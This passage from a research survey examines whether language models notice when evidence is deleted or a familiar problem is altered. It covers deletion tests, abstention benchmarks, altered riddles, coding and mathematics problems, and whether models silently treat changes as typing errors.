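The earliest tests of this kind withheld part of the input during training as well as testing. *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?* (Kaushik and Lipton, 2018) trained models on reading-comprehension data in which either the questions or the passages were random. In the Children's Book Test, a model reads 20 sentences of a story and fills in a missing word in the next sentence. When the missing word was a verb, a model that had only the incomplete sentence scored 55.7%, compared with 52.5% for the same kind of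 model with the whole story. Removing either input lowered scores far more on SQuAD, where a model with only the passage scored 14.8 F1 and one with only the question scored 4.0, compared with 79.1 for a model with both.

A low score of this kind doesn't guarantee that other models need the missing part. BERT, trained on complete questions, often gave the same SQuAD answer after Longpre and colleagues deleted the whole question.

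In natural language inference, the hypothesis alone often reveals the label. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier on the words and word pairs of the hypothesis, without the premise. It labelled 67.0% of SNLI items and about 53% of MNLI items correctly, compared with about 35% for always choosing the most common label. The crowdworkers, who had written one hypothesis per label for each premise, repeated certain patterns. They often contradicted a premise with "nobody" or "never", made a neutral hypothesis by adding a purpose, and made an entailed one by using a more general word, such as "animal" for "dog". In the same year, Poliak and colleagues found similar biases in several inference datasets.

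Hypotheses written by language models also contain clues to the correct label. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that classifiers do well on these hypotheses without the premise.

These results show that the data contain shortcuts, but not that a model trained on complete items uses them. Gururangan and colleagues investigated this by splitting the SNLI test set by whether their hypothesis-only classifier had labeled each item correctly. The best of three full models scored 93.4% on the items the classifier got right and 72.7% on the rest, which suggests that it relied partly on the same clues. It must also have used the premise, because 72.7% is far above chance and the clues in the hypothesis tend to mislead on those items.

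*What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?* (Sen and Saffari, 2020) tested this more directly. Sen and Saffari trained BERT models on complete questions, then cut the test questions down to their first word. F1 fell from 73.5 to 50.3 on Natural Questions, which consists of Google searches, and from 75.6 to 22.8 on SQuAD 2.0. Despite the larger drop on SQuAD 2.0, the model often answered when it should have abstained. Half of that dataset's questions have no answer, so abstaining every time, as a reader who saw only "Who" would, scores about 50. A score of 22.8 means that the model abstained on fewer than half of the unanswerable questions when given only their first word.

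### Deleting the supporting sentence

Cutting the question leaves it unclear what the user wants to know. Chaturvedi and colleagues, whose rewritten stories were discussed earlier, also ran a test that keeps the question and deletes the evidence from the text. They used CoQA, the dataset of conversations about stories, in which annotators had marked the passage that supports each answer. The deletion intervention has three steps.

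1. Cut off the story after the sentence with the marked evidence, in case later text repeats it. In one story, for instance, two separate lines reveal that Sandy's father has lost his job.
2. Delete every sentence that contains the marked evidence.
3. If the answer is a span that no longer appears in the story, add it at the end, because the fine-tuned models can only return words that are in the text.

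Suppose the question is where Alan goes after work, and the story says that he works in an office and then goes to a nearby park. The test changes the story to "Alan works in an office. park.", so the right response is "unknown". A second version of the test replaces the bare "park" with a sentence written by GPT-3.5 that contains the answer.

The table gives the percentage of answers that exactly matched the original answer, so a high percentage after deletion is a failure. The last column shows how often the model answered "unknown" in the version with the bare answer.

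| Model | Before deletion | After, bare answer added | After, sentence added | "Unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 72.1 | 57.8 | 46.3 | 3.8 |
| RoBERTa-large | 77.3 | 55.7 | 32.0 | 22.4 |
| XLNet-large | 78.5 | 44.3 | 42.4 | 31.7 |
| InstructGPT (text-davinci-002) | – | 46.4 | 40.4 | – |
| InstructGPT (text-davinci-003) | – | 28.0 | 17.3 | – |

The fine-tuned models still gave the original answer in about half of all cases. They had answered some questions wrongly before the deletion, so the share of their correct answers that stayed the same is higher, roughly 56% for XLNet-large and 80% for BERT-large. These estimates assume that few wrong answers became right, though the added words could have made some do so.

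The added words weaken the design. "Park" is the only place in the altered story besides the office, so even a careful reader might guess it, and a stray word at the end of a text stands out. On HotpotQA, RoBERTa-large matched the original answer more often after the deletion (70.0%) than before it (64.5%), presumably because the stray word pointed to the answer. When a full sentence was used instead, the figure dropped to 18.4%. BERT and XLNet show no such drop, so the stray word cannot explain their results. With the full sentence, RoBERTa-large hardly abstained more often and mostly gave a different unsupported answer, which is an error but not undersensitivity.

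The fine-tuned models also had little chance to learn to abstain. Only 1.26% of CoQA's training questions have the answer "unknown", and HotpotQA has none, so the HotpotQA results have the same problem as those on SQuAD 1.1. This explanation doesn't apply to the InstructGPT models, which could write any reply. Their figures may even be too low, because exact match is a strict measure for models that answer in their own words. However, their prompt apparently contained only the story and the questions, with no instruction to abstain when the story lacked an answer.

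### One missing example in a language puzzle

Majmudar and Filatova (2026) did ask models to abstain in *Load-Bearing Context*. They used 53 puzzles from the United Kingdom Linguistics Olympiad, a competition for school students. Each puzzle gives sentences or phrases in a language most solvers don't know, with English translations, and asks for further translations. The examples are meant to contain everything a solver needs. The prompt told the models to use only the information in the puzzle and to write "N/A" for any question they could not solve.

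From each puzzle, the researchers made one version by deleting an example at random and another by deleting the example that the most questions depend on. To find that example they defined the Question Damage Score, D_Q. For example j,

D_Q(j) = the number of questions that need a word found in example j and in no other example

A question needs a word if the word occurs in the question or in its official answer. A puzzle is fragile if D_Q(j) is above zero for at least one example, and robust if it is zero for all of them. Deleting any one example from a robust puzzle should leave every question solvable. By this measure, 46 of the puzzles are fragile and 7 are robust.

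A puzzle on Pali, an ancient Indian language, has six examples. Only the third, "samano tathāgato hoti" ("The philosopher is enlightened"), contains "hoti", the word for "is". Majmudar and Filatova mark two questions as unanswerable without that example. One asks for the English translation of "rājo gāmassa devo hoti", and the other for the Pali translation of "The meaning of the world is god".

Three models from early 2026 attempted the puzzles. Scores are the average percentage of exactly correct answers, and the last two columns count puzzles out of the 106 altered versions.

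| Model | Original | Targeted deletion | No examples at all | Abstained | Abstained only after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 42.5 | 40.6 | 17.3 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 31.3 | 29.3 | 15.1 | 30 | 21 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73.0 | 66.2 | 27.0 | 6 | 2 |

GPT-5.4 never abstained because of a deletion, and Gemini did so only twice. Claude did so 21 times, 10 after random deletions and 11 after targeted ones, so its abstentions were not closely related to the damage. These counts are per puzzle, so they don't show whether the question a model abstained on had lost its evidence.

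Only Gemini's drop in score was statistically significant. The small drops are hard to interpret because a deletion damages only a few questions per puzzle and the average includes all the others. Majmudar and Filatova therefore looked at individual puzzles. They gave each model the original puzzle, its answer key and the altered version, and asked whether the original answers still held. Gemini judged that 34 of the 53 targeted deletions made the puzzle unsolvable. In 18 of those 34 cases, it had scored at least as well on the altered puzzle as on the original.

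Some of the 18 cases are weak evidence. On a puzzle about Saisiyat, Gemini scored zero both times, so its score could not fall. On the Cherokee puzzle, its score rose from 70% to 90%, which Majmudar and Filatova find hard to reconcile with reasoning from the examples. But each model attempted each version only once, and chance could change a score by that much. On another puzzle, Gemini's score fell from 100% to 60% after a deletion it had judged harmless. The clearest cases are Estonian, Swedish and Welsh, where Gemini answered every question correctly without an example it had judged necessary.

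Majmudar and Filatova acknowledge the main caveat, which is that a solver may be able to rebuild a missing word from its parts. For example, another question in the Pali puzzle asks for "The philosopher sits down", which needs "samano", a word that also occurs only in the third example. But the fourth example has "samane" for "philosophers", and other singular subjects end in "-o", so a good solver can form "samano" without having seen it. Majmudar and Filatova describe their word-based score as conservative, but it overstates the damage in cases like this one.

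The same puzzle also has a leak that the score does not cover, because the score checks only whether a word survives in the other examples. The word "hoti" still appears in the question "rājo gāmassa devo hoti". The puzzle supplies the words for king, god and village, and another example shows how to form "the minister's". A solver can therefore work out that the sentence is about a king and a village's god and that "hoti" probably means "is", then use "hoti" in the other translation. Gemini got seven of the eight Pali questions right both before and after the deletion, so it must have answered at least one of the two marked questions correctly without the third example, which it could have done by reasoning alone.

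A model that rarely abstains on this test is therefore not always making a mistake. The three judge models' verdicts suggest that many deletions did make the puzzle unsolvable, but the judges disagreed about how many. Of the 46 fragile puzzles, Gemini rated 33 unsolvable after the targeted deletion, Claude 28 and GPT-5.4 23.

### How often do models abstain at all?

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) measured abstention on a much larger scale, with 20 models, 20 datasets and over 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some of these questions have no answer for reasons unrelated to deletion, such as a false premise. For three of the datasets, the researchers removed everything before the final question in mathematics and science problems, so a word problem might shrink to "How much did she pay in total?"

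The main score is recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained. It ranged from almost zero on one medical dataset to nearly perfect on a set of questions whose answers are unknown. Larger models were hardly better than smaller ones. Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters abstained about as well as the version with 8 billion.

Training models to reason made abstention worse by an average of 24% across two pairs of models, each made up of a reasoning model and the ordinary model it was built from. The reasoning models often invented the missing information and then used it to solve the problem. They did this even in mathematics, where the same training had made them more accurate. Letting one of them reason for longer raised its accuracy further, but its abstention stayed flat or declined. The written reasoning sometimes included doubts that were missing from the final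 answer. Adding an instruction on when to abstain improved abstention recall without causing many more needless abstentions.

A small language model decided which replies counted as abstentions. It agreed with human annotators 88% of the time, which is accurate enough to detect large differences but not small ones. The tested models, which include GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, are several generations old. Results on the olympiad puzzles suggest that the problem persisted into early 2026, but the two tests are too different to show whether it had become smaller.

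A model that abstains has not necessarily noticed that evidence is missing. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) added "Unknown" as a third option to logic questions whose answer was definitely "true" or "false". Three models then chose "Unknown" 34.5% of the time, and their accuracy fell by about 20 points on average. Adding an unrelated word such as "Cerulean" instead had almost the same effect. Adding "Unknown" to multiple-choice questions with four ordinary options made little difference.

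Ling and colleagues then removed the extra option and repeated the questions on which the models had abstained. The models got about 66% of them right, and the paper concludes that they could have answered all along. That conclusion is too strong for questions with two possible answers. If a model can answer a share k of the questions and picks at random on the rest, its expected accuracy is k + (1 − k)/2, which equals 66% when k is 32%. By this estimate, the models could answer only about a third of these questions, and their abstention on the others may have been justified. The models also chose "Unknown" far more often when it was the correct answer, and larger models in one family showed less of the effect.

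The finding still matters for deletion tests that let models abstain. If a model abstains on a third of the questions with all the evidence present, a similar rate after the deletion is no evidence that it detected the change. Running both versions and counting only the new abstentions, as Majmudar and Filatova did, corrects for this. Without this correction, they would have credited Claude with 30 abstentions instead of 21.

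### Explaining a right answer without evidence

Questions about missing images are an extreme case. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models 200 questions about images without supplying the images. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and several others confidently described details of them more than 60% of the time on average. On six standard image and video benchmarks, four models kept 70 to 80% of their accuracy without the images or videos. Part of this is luck, because most of the questions are multiple choice. On a set of microscopy questions, GPT-5.1 was right 43.8% of the time without the images and 61.5% with them. Guessing among five options would give 20%, so it kept (43.8 − 20) / (61.5 − 20), or 57%, of its above-chance accuracy. When told that there was no image and asked to guess, GPT-5.1 did worse on all three benchmarks tested than when the missing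 image wasn't mentioned, so asking for guesses understates what a model can get from the text alone.

A model can answer correctly without the evidence because it learned the item, or the facts behind it, in training. The olympiad puzzles and their answers are public, and the three models got 15 to 27% of the answers right with no examples. A model could also answer without having seen the puzzles if it had learned the language from other text. Estonian, Swedish and Welsh, on which Gemini had a perfect score after the deletion, all have a large written record.

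A model can also guess from what answers are usually like. Sen and Saffari wrote a program that returned the first person in the passage for a "who" question, the first date for a "when" question, and so on. It scored 35.9 F1 on Natural Questions, about half BERT's score with the complete question.

The remaining explanation is that the input still contains enough information to determine the answer after the deletion, as it did with "hoti". The right answer is then unchanged, h(x′) = h(x), and the model is correct to keep it.

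No single design in these studies excludes all three explanations.

| Design | Memory | Typical answers | Information left in the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the marked evidence and all later text | possible | possible | less likely |
| Remove the whole context or image | possible | possible | only in the question |
| Replace names with arbitrary labels | unlikely | possible | possible |
| Train an older model on the questions alone, then test it on unpublished ones | ruled out for test items | possible | only in the question |
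| Generate new problems and cut one necessary step | ruled out | unlikely if the answer is a number | ruled out |

The CNN dataset, one of those that Kaushik and Lipton examined, replaces names with labels. A model that saw only the article, without the question, still picked the right label 38.3% of the time. An article mentions 26 labelled entities on average, so picking at random would be right about 4% of the time. The structure of the article can explain this result, for instance if the answer tends to be an entity that the article mentions often. Knowledge about the people in the news can't explain it, because the labels hide their names.

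Asadi and colleagues used the fourth design, training a small text-only model on the public questions and answers from a large chest X-ray question set, without the images. On the held-out test, it beat every multimodal model they compared it with and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. The model was released a year before the question set, so it cannot have memorised the test items, and its success must come from typical answers and clues in the wording of the questions.

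They also propose cleaning existing benchmarks by dropping every question that any of the compared models gets right without the image. With three models, this removed 77% of the microscopy questions. Many of those may have been sound, because three models guessing independently among five options would remove about 49% of the questions (1 − 0.8³) by luck.

The last design in the table gives the cleanest test. Majmudar and Filatova describe TreeCut, a 2025 collection of artificial arithmetic problems. A program builds each problem from a chain of relations, such as the price of one dish in terms of another, and then deletes one relation that the solution needs. Because the program generated the whole chain, it can establish that the altered problem has no answer. This can't be guaranteed for the olympiad puzzles, because nobody has a complete list of what each question depends on. However,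 people wrote those puzzles, so they are closer to the texts in which models have to detect missing information in practice.

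## What happens when a familiar problem is altered so that its known answer is wrong?

When a model solved a puzzle with an example deleted, Majmudar and Filatova could not tell whether it was reproducing the published answer from memory. Memorization is easier to detect with an altered version of a famous problem. The researcher picks a problem that probably appeared many times in the model's training data, changes one condition so that the well-known solution fails, and counts how often the model still gives that solution. This makes detection easier because the researcher knows in advance which wrong answer to look for.

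An early case came from Codex, an OpenAI model for writing programs. *Codex Hacks HackerRank* (2022) gave it a problem from a practice site that asked for the sum of the elements of a set, and Codex solved it. When the problem was changed to ask for the product, Codex returned the same program, which computed the sum. The researchers found 20 problems that were easy to alter in this way. Codex failed 17 of the altered versions, often by returning the original solution.

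### Riddles with the trick taken out

In a well-known riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday. The solution is that Friday is the name of his horse. If he rides out on Monday instead, there is no trick, because three days after Friday is Monday. Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, altered 30 riddles like this, changing a few words so that a literal answer was enough. (The cowboy in their test set arrives on Sunday and stays one night.)

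A study reported in June 2026 tested nine models and 100 adults. Each model answered every item ten times, and each adult answered six items. The models had to give one definitive answer and explain it in a sentence. None had extended reasoning enabled, so the scores don't measure how they would do with time to work through the problem.

| | Genuine riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Nine models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
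| 100 people | 50.5% | 80.5% |

All nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, did worse on the altered riddles than on the genuine ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest drop. It answered 91% of all items correctly, so it must have solved at least about 82% of the altered riddles, even if it solved every genuine one.

In 90.8% of their errors on altered riddles, the models relied on a trick. Given their accuracy, this means they gave a wrong trick answer to about 45% of the altered riddles. Not all of these answers show undersensitivity in the strict sense, because the scoring recorded only whether a reply used a trick and would count a new trick as well as the old one.

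Fascendini and colleagues also changed the scoring during the study, accepting answers other than the intended ones after finding that some riddles had more than one valid answer. The pattern is the same under the original scoring. People, for example, scored 36.7% on genuine riddles and 77.4% on altered ones.

To test for memorization, the researchers gave each model the first 40% of each genuine riddle and asked it to supply the rest word for word. Some models reproduced up to 43% of the riddles almost exactly. Models that recalled more riddles also solved more of them.

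The researchers then compared individual riddles using odds, the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. Stronger memorisation of a riddle was associated with higher odds of solving it (an odds ratio of 1.43) and lower odds of solving its altered version (0.76). Starting from a 50% chance of a right answer, these ratios would give 59% and 43%. This is a correlation, but general ability can't explain it, because a better solver should do better on both versions, while a memorised answer would help with the original and hurt with the altered one.

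The human scores are less comparable to the models' scores than they appear in the table. Participants already knew the riddle in only 8 of 600 trials, which the analysis excluded, so most had no memorized answer to fall back on. Someone who had known the cowboy riddle since childhood might also answer "the horse" without listening to the end. But the human scores show that the altered riddles make sense and that most readers take them literally.

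### Programs that still pass the old tests

Programming problems allow an automatic check because each comes with tests that a correct program must pass. If the task changes and the new program still passes the old tests, the model has probably returned the old solution. *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, the July 2025 study of 50 LeetCode problems, used this check on 11,853 programs from six models. It applied up to ten successive edits to each description. One series of edits deleted words, another replaced ordinary terms with obscure technical ones, and a third changed key words, such as "max" to "min".

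The study ran each series with the original function name and again with the neutral name "solved". The table shows typical pass rates on the original tests.

| Edit | Original function name | Neutral name |
|---|---|---|
| Words deleted | 85% | 65% |
| Obscure terms added | 56% | 46% |
| Key word reversed | 46% | 34% |

A function name such as "countSegments" often describes the task, so a model can guess which problem it belongs to even if most of the description is missing. Replacing the name lowered the pass rate by 10 to 20 points, so the models had evidently been using it to identify the problem. Other clues remained, such as the function's inputs.

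The models failed on roughly 8 to 15% of the problems before any edit, so an 85% success rate after deletion means that removing words barely hurt their performance. But because the problem's name was left intact, a competent programmer might also conclude that the user wanted the familiar LeetCode problem, in which case the right answer would be unchanged, h(x′) = h(x). The prompt also required Python code, so the models could not ask for the missing details. The deletion result is therefore weak evidence of undersensitivity, though it is good evidence that the models knew the problems.

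The size of the deletion is also uncertain. It was 90% of the prompt according to the abstract, but according to the method section, each step removed 10% of the remaining words. Ten such steps would leave 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, of the text, so they would remove only 65%. Yet in the results, the neutral-name series collapsed after at least 80% of the words were removed. Each step therefore probably removed 10% of the original length.

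Reversing a key word is a much better test of undersensitivity, because the new task usually needs a different program. With the function name intact, 46% of programs still passed the old tests. The study describes the other 54% as having adapted, but this is probably an overestimate, because a program that fails the old tests may not solve the new task either. Some programs failed even on unedited problems.

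The 46% figure has problems too. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the word changes, and according to the study, some of the new tasks may have been compatible with the old tests. The figure is also an average over a series of changes. By the tenth change, the pass rate was below 30% for most of the models run without extended reasoning, so it was presumably above 46% after a single change.

New tests would settle most of this, and *Evaluating Harmful Memorization in LLM Code Generation* (2025) describes a way to make them. The method changes one piece of logic in the reference solution, generates a matching description that stays close to the original, and runs the new solution against rewritten tests. Programmers then check that the description and solution agree. A program has adapted to the change if it passes the new tests rather than only the old ones.

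The results of the LeetCode study hardly support the claim in its abstract that reasoning models were less sensitive to changed meaning than their ordinary counterparts. After key words were reversed, reasoning models passed the old tests 1.6 points more often, which was not significant. The gap was significant only for obscure terms, at 4.0 points, and the right program in those cases is debatable. To save money, the researchers ran the reasoning models only with the neutral function name and never on the deletion series. The 85% and 46% in the table therefore come only from GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

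### Schoolbook mathematics with one condition changed

Suppose an infection doubles every day and takes six days to reach a whole city. It reaches half the city on day five. If the number of cases instead grows by the same amount every day, the infection reaches half the city on day three. *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Mathematics?* (Ma, Xie and colleagues, 2024) made this kind of change to problems from the Cognitive Reflection Test, a psychological test whose questions tend to prompt a quick wrong answer.

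Five models of the time, including GPT-4, averaged 86.8% on the original growth problems and 12.5% on the altered ones. In about half of their errors, they followed the original solution to the original answer. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, scored 10.0% across three kinds of altered problem, and in 82.5% of its wrong answers it treated the problem as the original. In a small human comparison, five researchers found the altered growth problems easier than the originals.

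In *Recitation over Reasoning*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) built RoR-Bench, a larger test in Chinese with 158 pairs of text problems and 57 pairs of problems about images. Seventeen annotators collected brain teasers and children's puzzles, then altered them with as few wording changes as possible. Each altered problem had to require a different method and have only one reasonable answer, and annotators could not simply change the numbers.

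In one familiar problem, two cars set off towards each other from cities 300 km apart, at 60 and 70 km/h, and meet after 300/130 hours, or about 2.3 hours. In the altered version, they drive away from each other and never meet. OpenAI's o1 got the altered version wrong, both in Chinese and in English translation.

In April 2025, Yan and colleagues tested 23 language models on text problems and found that they scored an average of 52 points lower on altered versions than on the originals. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 86.5% to 22.7%. On image problems the average drop was 35 points, but the drops varied widely. GPT-4.5 fell from 91.2% to 17.9%, while Amazon's Nova Pro fell only from 60.4% to 51.6%. Many of the images were famous optical illusions, and the OpenAI models that fell furthest were more likely to name the illusion in their replies. Recognising the picture, which helped them with the original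 questions, apparently made them more likely to get the altered ones wrong.

GPT-4o produced these scores by judging only whether each answer was right. Yan and colleagues infer recitation from the size of the drop and from individual replies, but they did not count how many errors repeated the old solution. The inference is plausible for problems this simple, since few models of 2025 would have had trouble working out that cars driving apart never meet. It is weaker for the 32 altered text problems that have no solution, because models tend to invent answers to unanswerable questions even when the questions are unfamiliar.

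### Tracing an error to the old solution

Separating recitation from ordinary failure matters more when the mathematics is harder. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) included a control for this. Twelve doctoral students wrote two altered versions of each of 279 problems, chosen from the hardest in MATH, a set of American competition problems. The simple edit changed the answer but left the method intact. The hard edit changed just as little of the wording but made the original method fail. The table gives some of the scores from February 2025.

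| Model | Original | Simple edit | Hard edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.6% | 31.5% | 10.0% |

The middle column shows that the strongest models had not just memorised final answers. If they had, they would have got the simple edits wrong too. The drop in the last column is harder to interpret. The hard edits are designed to require more advanced mathematics, so some of the drop would have occurred even if the models had never seen the original problems.

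Huang and colleagues examined problems where a model solved one of the easier versions but failed the hard one. They inspected 20 errors and attributed 40% of o1-mini's and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to reusing the old method or assumptions. With so few cases, the 40% figure could be off by about 20 percentage points in either direction.

Claude answered one altered problem with the answer to the original. In the original, three of ten people around a table are chosen at random, and the question is how likely they are to be sitting in consecutive seats. The answer is 1/12. In the altered version, the three speak in a set order, and the first and third speakers must both be sitting next to the second. Any of the ten people can be the second speaker, and the two neighbours can speak in either order, so 20 of the 720 possible orders qualify and the answer is 1/36. Claude correctly reasoned that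 all three must be sitting together, but it ignored the requirement that the person in the middle speak second and answered 1/12. In 20 further attempts it was right half the time, and 30% of its mistakes were of this kind.

For 15 of the 18 models, the original problem's answer accounted for less than 10% of the errors on hard edits. The models mostly reused a method or an assumption and reached a new wrong answer. By the strict definition, most of these errors are not undersensitivity, though they may have the same cause. A test that checks only for the old answer would miss them.

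Another experiment supports the idea that old solutions can mislead a model. The researchers put the original problem and its solution in the prompt as an example. For the large commercial models, the example fixed 24 to 40% of the earlier errors on hard edits, but it also turned many right answers into wrong ones. For most models, the net gain was under five points. Some answers would have changed on a second attempt anyway, so the example did not cause every new error.

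Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, examined how the old solution influenced a model's written reasoning. Their test, ReasoningTrap, has 84 altered problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) and a subset of MATH, and 80 altered versions of ten classic puzzles. In one puzzle, the pair of rabbits from the Fibonacci problem is "permanently infertile", so the population never grows. A reasoning model changed this to "temporarily infertile" and calculated the Fibonacci sequence.

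Their contamination ratio is the share of paragraphs in the reasoning that resemble the original solution more than the correct one. If r₁ to rₚ are the paragraphs, and sim is the similarity between the embeddings of two texts, then:

contamination = (1/p) × the number of paragraphs rᵢ for which sim(rᵢ, old solution) > sim(rᵢ, new solution)

If 12 of 20 paragraphs are closer to the old solution, the ratio is 0.6. Accuracy changed little while the ratio stayed below about 0.4, and fell sharply above that. In the wrong answers, contamination also grew as the reasoning went on. The measure is rough because it also counts paragraphs that describe the old solution in order to reject it, which may be why low ratios had little effect on accuracy.

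### Does longer reasoning help?

ReasoningTrap compared models with and without long reasoning. The table gives some of the May 2025 accuracy scores on the altered problems. The first three rows compare two modes of the same model, and the last two compare an ordinary model with a reasoning model from the same developer.

| Model | Puzzles, without | Puzzles, with | AIME, without | AIME, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
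| Qwen3-32B | 67.7% | 37.2% | 43.4% | 29.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.3% | 52.8% | 50.7% | 46.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.9% | 65.6% | 52.2% | 46.1% |
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | 54.0% | 50.6% | 45.6% | 39.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B and QwQ-32B | 30.2% | 38.4% | 45.8% | 42.5% |

Long reasoning lowered the score in nine of the ten comparisons, but several of the differences are small, and the AIME part has only 34 problems. The effect is large and consistent only for Qwen3. When Jang and colleagues cut off Qwen3-32B's reasoning after 2,000 tokens, its accuracy on the altered AIME problems rose from 29.6% to 51.5%, but its accuracy on the originals fell from 72.8% to 28.7%. The model evidently needed the extra reasoning to solve the original problems, but on the altered ones that reasoning led it to solve the originals instead.

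A later test, *PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025), suggests the opposite. It uses 149 altered versions of 25 classic puzzles. In results reported in October 2025, OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length, scored 59.7%, and GPT-4o, which does not, scored 29.5%. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 58.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 48.3%. But these pairs differ in much more than reasoning. OpenAI released o3 almost a year after GPT-4o, and Pro is a stronger model than Flash. The ReasoningTrap comparisons within one model isolate reasoning better, but they cover only four models, two of them versions of Qwen3, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's score on ReasoningTrap's puzzles hardly changed.

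*How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (June 2026) tested models on classic probability problems and reworked versions of them, and the models without active reasoning, such as GLM 5 and Grok 4, did worst. Most of the reworked problems disguise the story but keep the old solution, so they test whether a model recognises a familiar problem rather than whether it notices that the answer has changed. The exception is the Monty Hall problem. In the classic version, a game-show contestant chooses one of three doors, the host opens another that has no prize behind it, and the contestant should switch to the last door. In the reworked version the contestant should stay, but several models still recommended switching.

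Greater general ability doesn't reliably solve the problem either. Chen, Zhu and colleagues found no meaningful link between a model's size and how well it avoided the old diagnosis in altered patient histories. On RoR-Bench, however, models that did better on the original problems also tended to do better on the altered ones, though they all scored badly on those.

As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published results for current models on RoR-Bench, ReasoningTrap or MATH-Perturb. The existing scores describe models from 2024 and the first half of 2025, and may no longer hold. The riddle study is the best guide to newer models. Gemini 3.1 Pro's result suggests that the fault can become much smaller, but the other eight models still used a trick on more than a third of the altered riddles.

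### Could the model be correcting a typing error?

A model that answers the original problem may have detected the change and treated it as a mistake. People make mistakes when copying well-known problems, and helpful readers often correct them silently. The question about the two cars is how many hours they need to meet, which presupposes that they will, so "opposite directions" looks like a mistake. In a stronger example from the LeetCode study, edits to a problem about counting stretches of "non-space characters" changed "characters" to "phonemes" and then to "morphemes". Text doesn't contain non-space morphemes in any ordinary sense, so treating the word as an error is probably the best response.

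Jang and colleagues found that reasoning models often assumed the altered condition was a typing or translation error and dismissed it. The researchers accept that this is not wrong in itself.

Yan and colleagues tested the explanation directly by assuring the model in every prompt that the problem was correct and instructing it to follow the problem's literal meaning. The table shows the effect on text problems in April 2025.

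| Model | Original | Original, with guarantee | Altered | Altered, with guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 86.1% | 86.2% | 29.9% | 41.0% |
| GPT-4.5 Preview | 80.9% | 79.0% | 26.6% | 37.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 81.9% | 44.4% | 20.9% | 31.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 86.5% | 86.1% | 22.7% | 26.3% |
| Hunyuan Turbo-S | 86.1% | 86.6% | 19.4% | 17.3% |

For o1, the guarantee recovered 11 of the 56 points lost to the alteration. Across all the models, it reduced the average loss from 52 points to 47. If the models had mainly been correcting what they took to be errors, and had believed the guarantee, the gain should have been far larger.

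Reading a problem too literally can lower a model's score, so some flexibility about a user's exact words is clearly useful. With the guarantee, Gemini 2.0 Pro's score on the original problems fell by more than 37 points. Yan and colleagues found that the guarantee often made models too strict about wording. When asked whether a game was fair, for instance, they would question the definition of fairness and decline to answer.

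The guarantee doesn't seem to have misled the models much on problems with no solution, even though a "correct" problem might be expected to have one. On those problems, o1's score rose from 13.8% to 26.9% and DeepSeek-R1's from 3.1% to 8.8%.

Jang and colleagues ran a similar test on Qwen3-32B in May 2025, telling it that the problem contained no typing errors and that it must follow the instructions. The best of three versions of this hint raised its accuracy on the altered AIME problems from 29.6% to 42.7%, which closed about 30% of the gap to its 72.8% accuracy on the originals. On the altered MATH problems, the best hint closed about 18% of the gap. Even these figures may overstate how much of the gap arises because the model takes the alterations for errors, since an instruction to follow the wording exactly could also make a model read more carefully.

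A model may not believe a guarantee that the problem's wording is intentional, in which case some of the remaining failures would still be deliberate corrections. But some replies are very hard to defend as corrections. One puzzle included a statement that it was not a Tower of Hanoi problem, the classic puzzle about moving discs between pegs. A model treated that statement as a typing error and solved the Tower of Hanoi, though nobody types such a sentence by accident. The altered seating problem adds a new condition about who speaks when, which is also unlikely to be a slip.

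The riddles are a different kind of counterexample, because the altered versions make sense as written. Readers correct errors to turn nonsense into sense, but a story about a cowboy who arrives on Friday and leaves three days later on Monday needs no correction. The model has to ignore a coherent story to give the original answer, that Friday is the horse's name. Fascendini and colleagues consider a related defence, that text in the form of a riddle nearly always contains a trick, so expecting one is rational. Asking "How is that possible?" about an ordinary visit strengthens the expectation. But people who read the same question took the story literally far more often than the models did.

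A model that suspects an error can also mention it. *BrokenMath* (2025), a test in which models try to prove theorems that have been altered to be false, labels replies that point out the error and solve a corrected problem separately from replies that only detect it. Under a scheme like this, a model that wrote "I assume the cars drive towards each other" would get credit for noticing the change. The user could then correct the assumption, which is impossible if the model replaces the problem without saying so.

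## How does undersensitivity differ from oversensitivity to synonyms, and does curing one worsen the other?

Users usually want a model to overlook the small difference in wording caused by a typing error and silently correct it. Developers also train models to overlook other harmless differences, such as replacing a word with a synonym. This training could worsen undersensitivity if the model also learns to overlook changes that matter.

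One example from Chen and colleagues shows both faults. BERT correctly classified the questions "What's the difference between analog and digital system?" and "What's the main difference between digital and analog?" as duplicates, with 92.2% confidence. When "digitized" replaced "digital", it switched to "non-duplicate", which is oversensitivity. It also showed undersensitivity, because it still predicted "duplicate" when "sameness" replaced "difference", and its confidence rose to 97.6%.

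| | Synonym attack | Undersensitivity attack |
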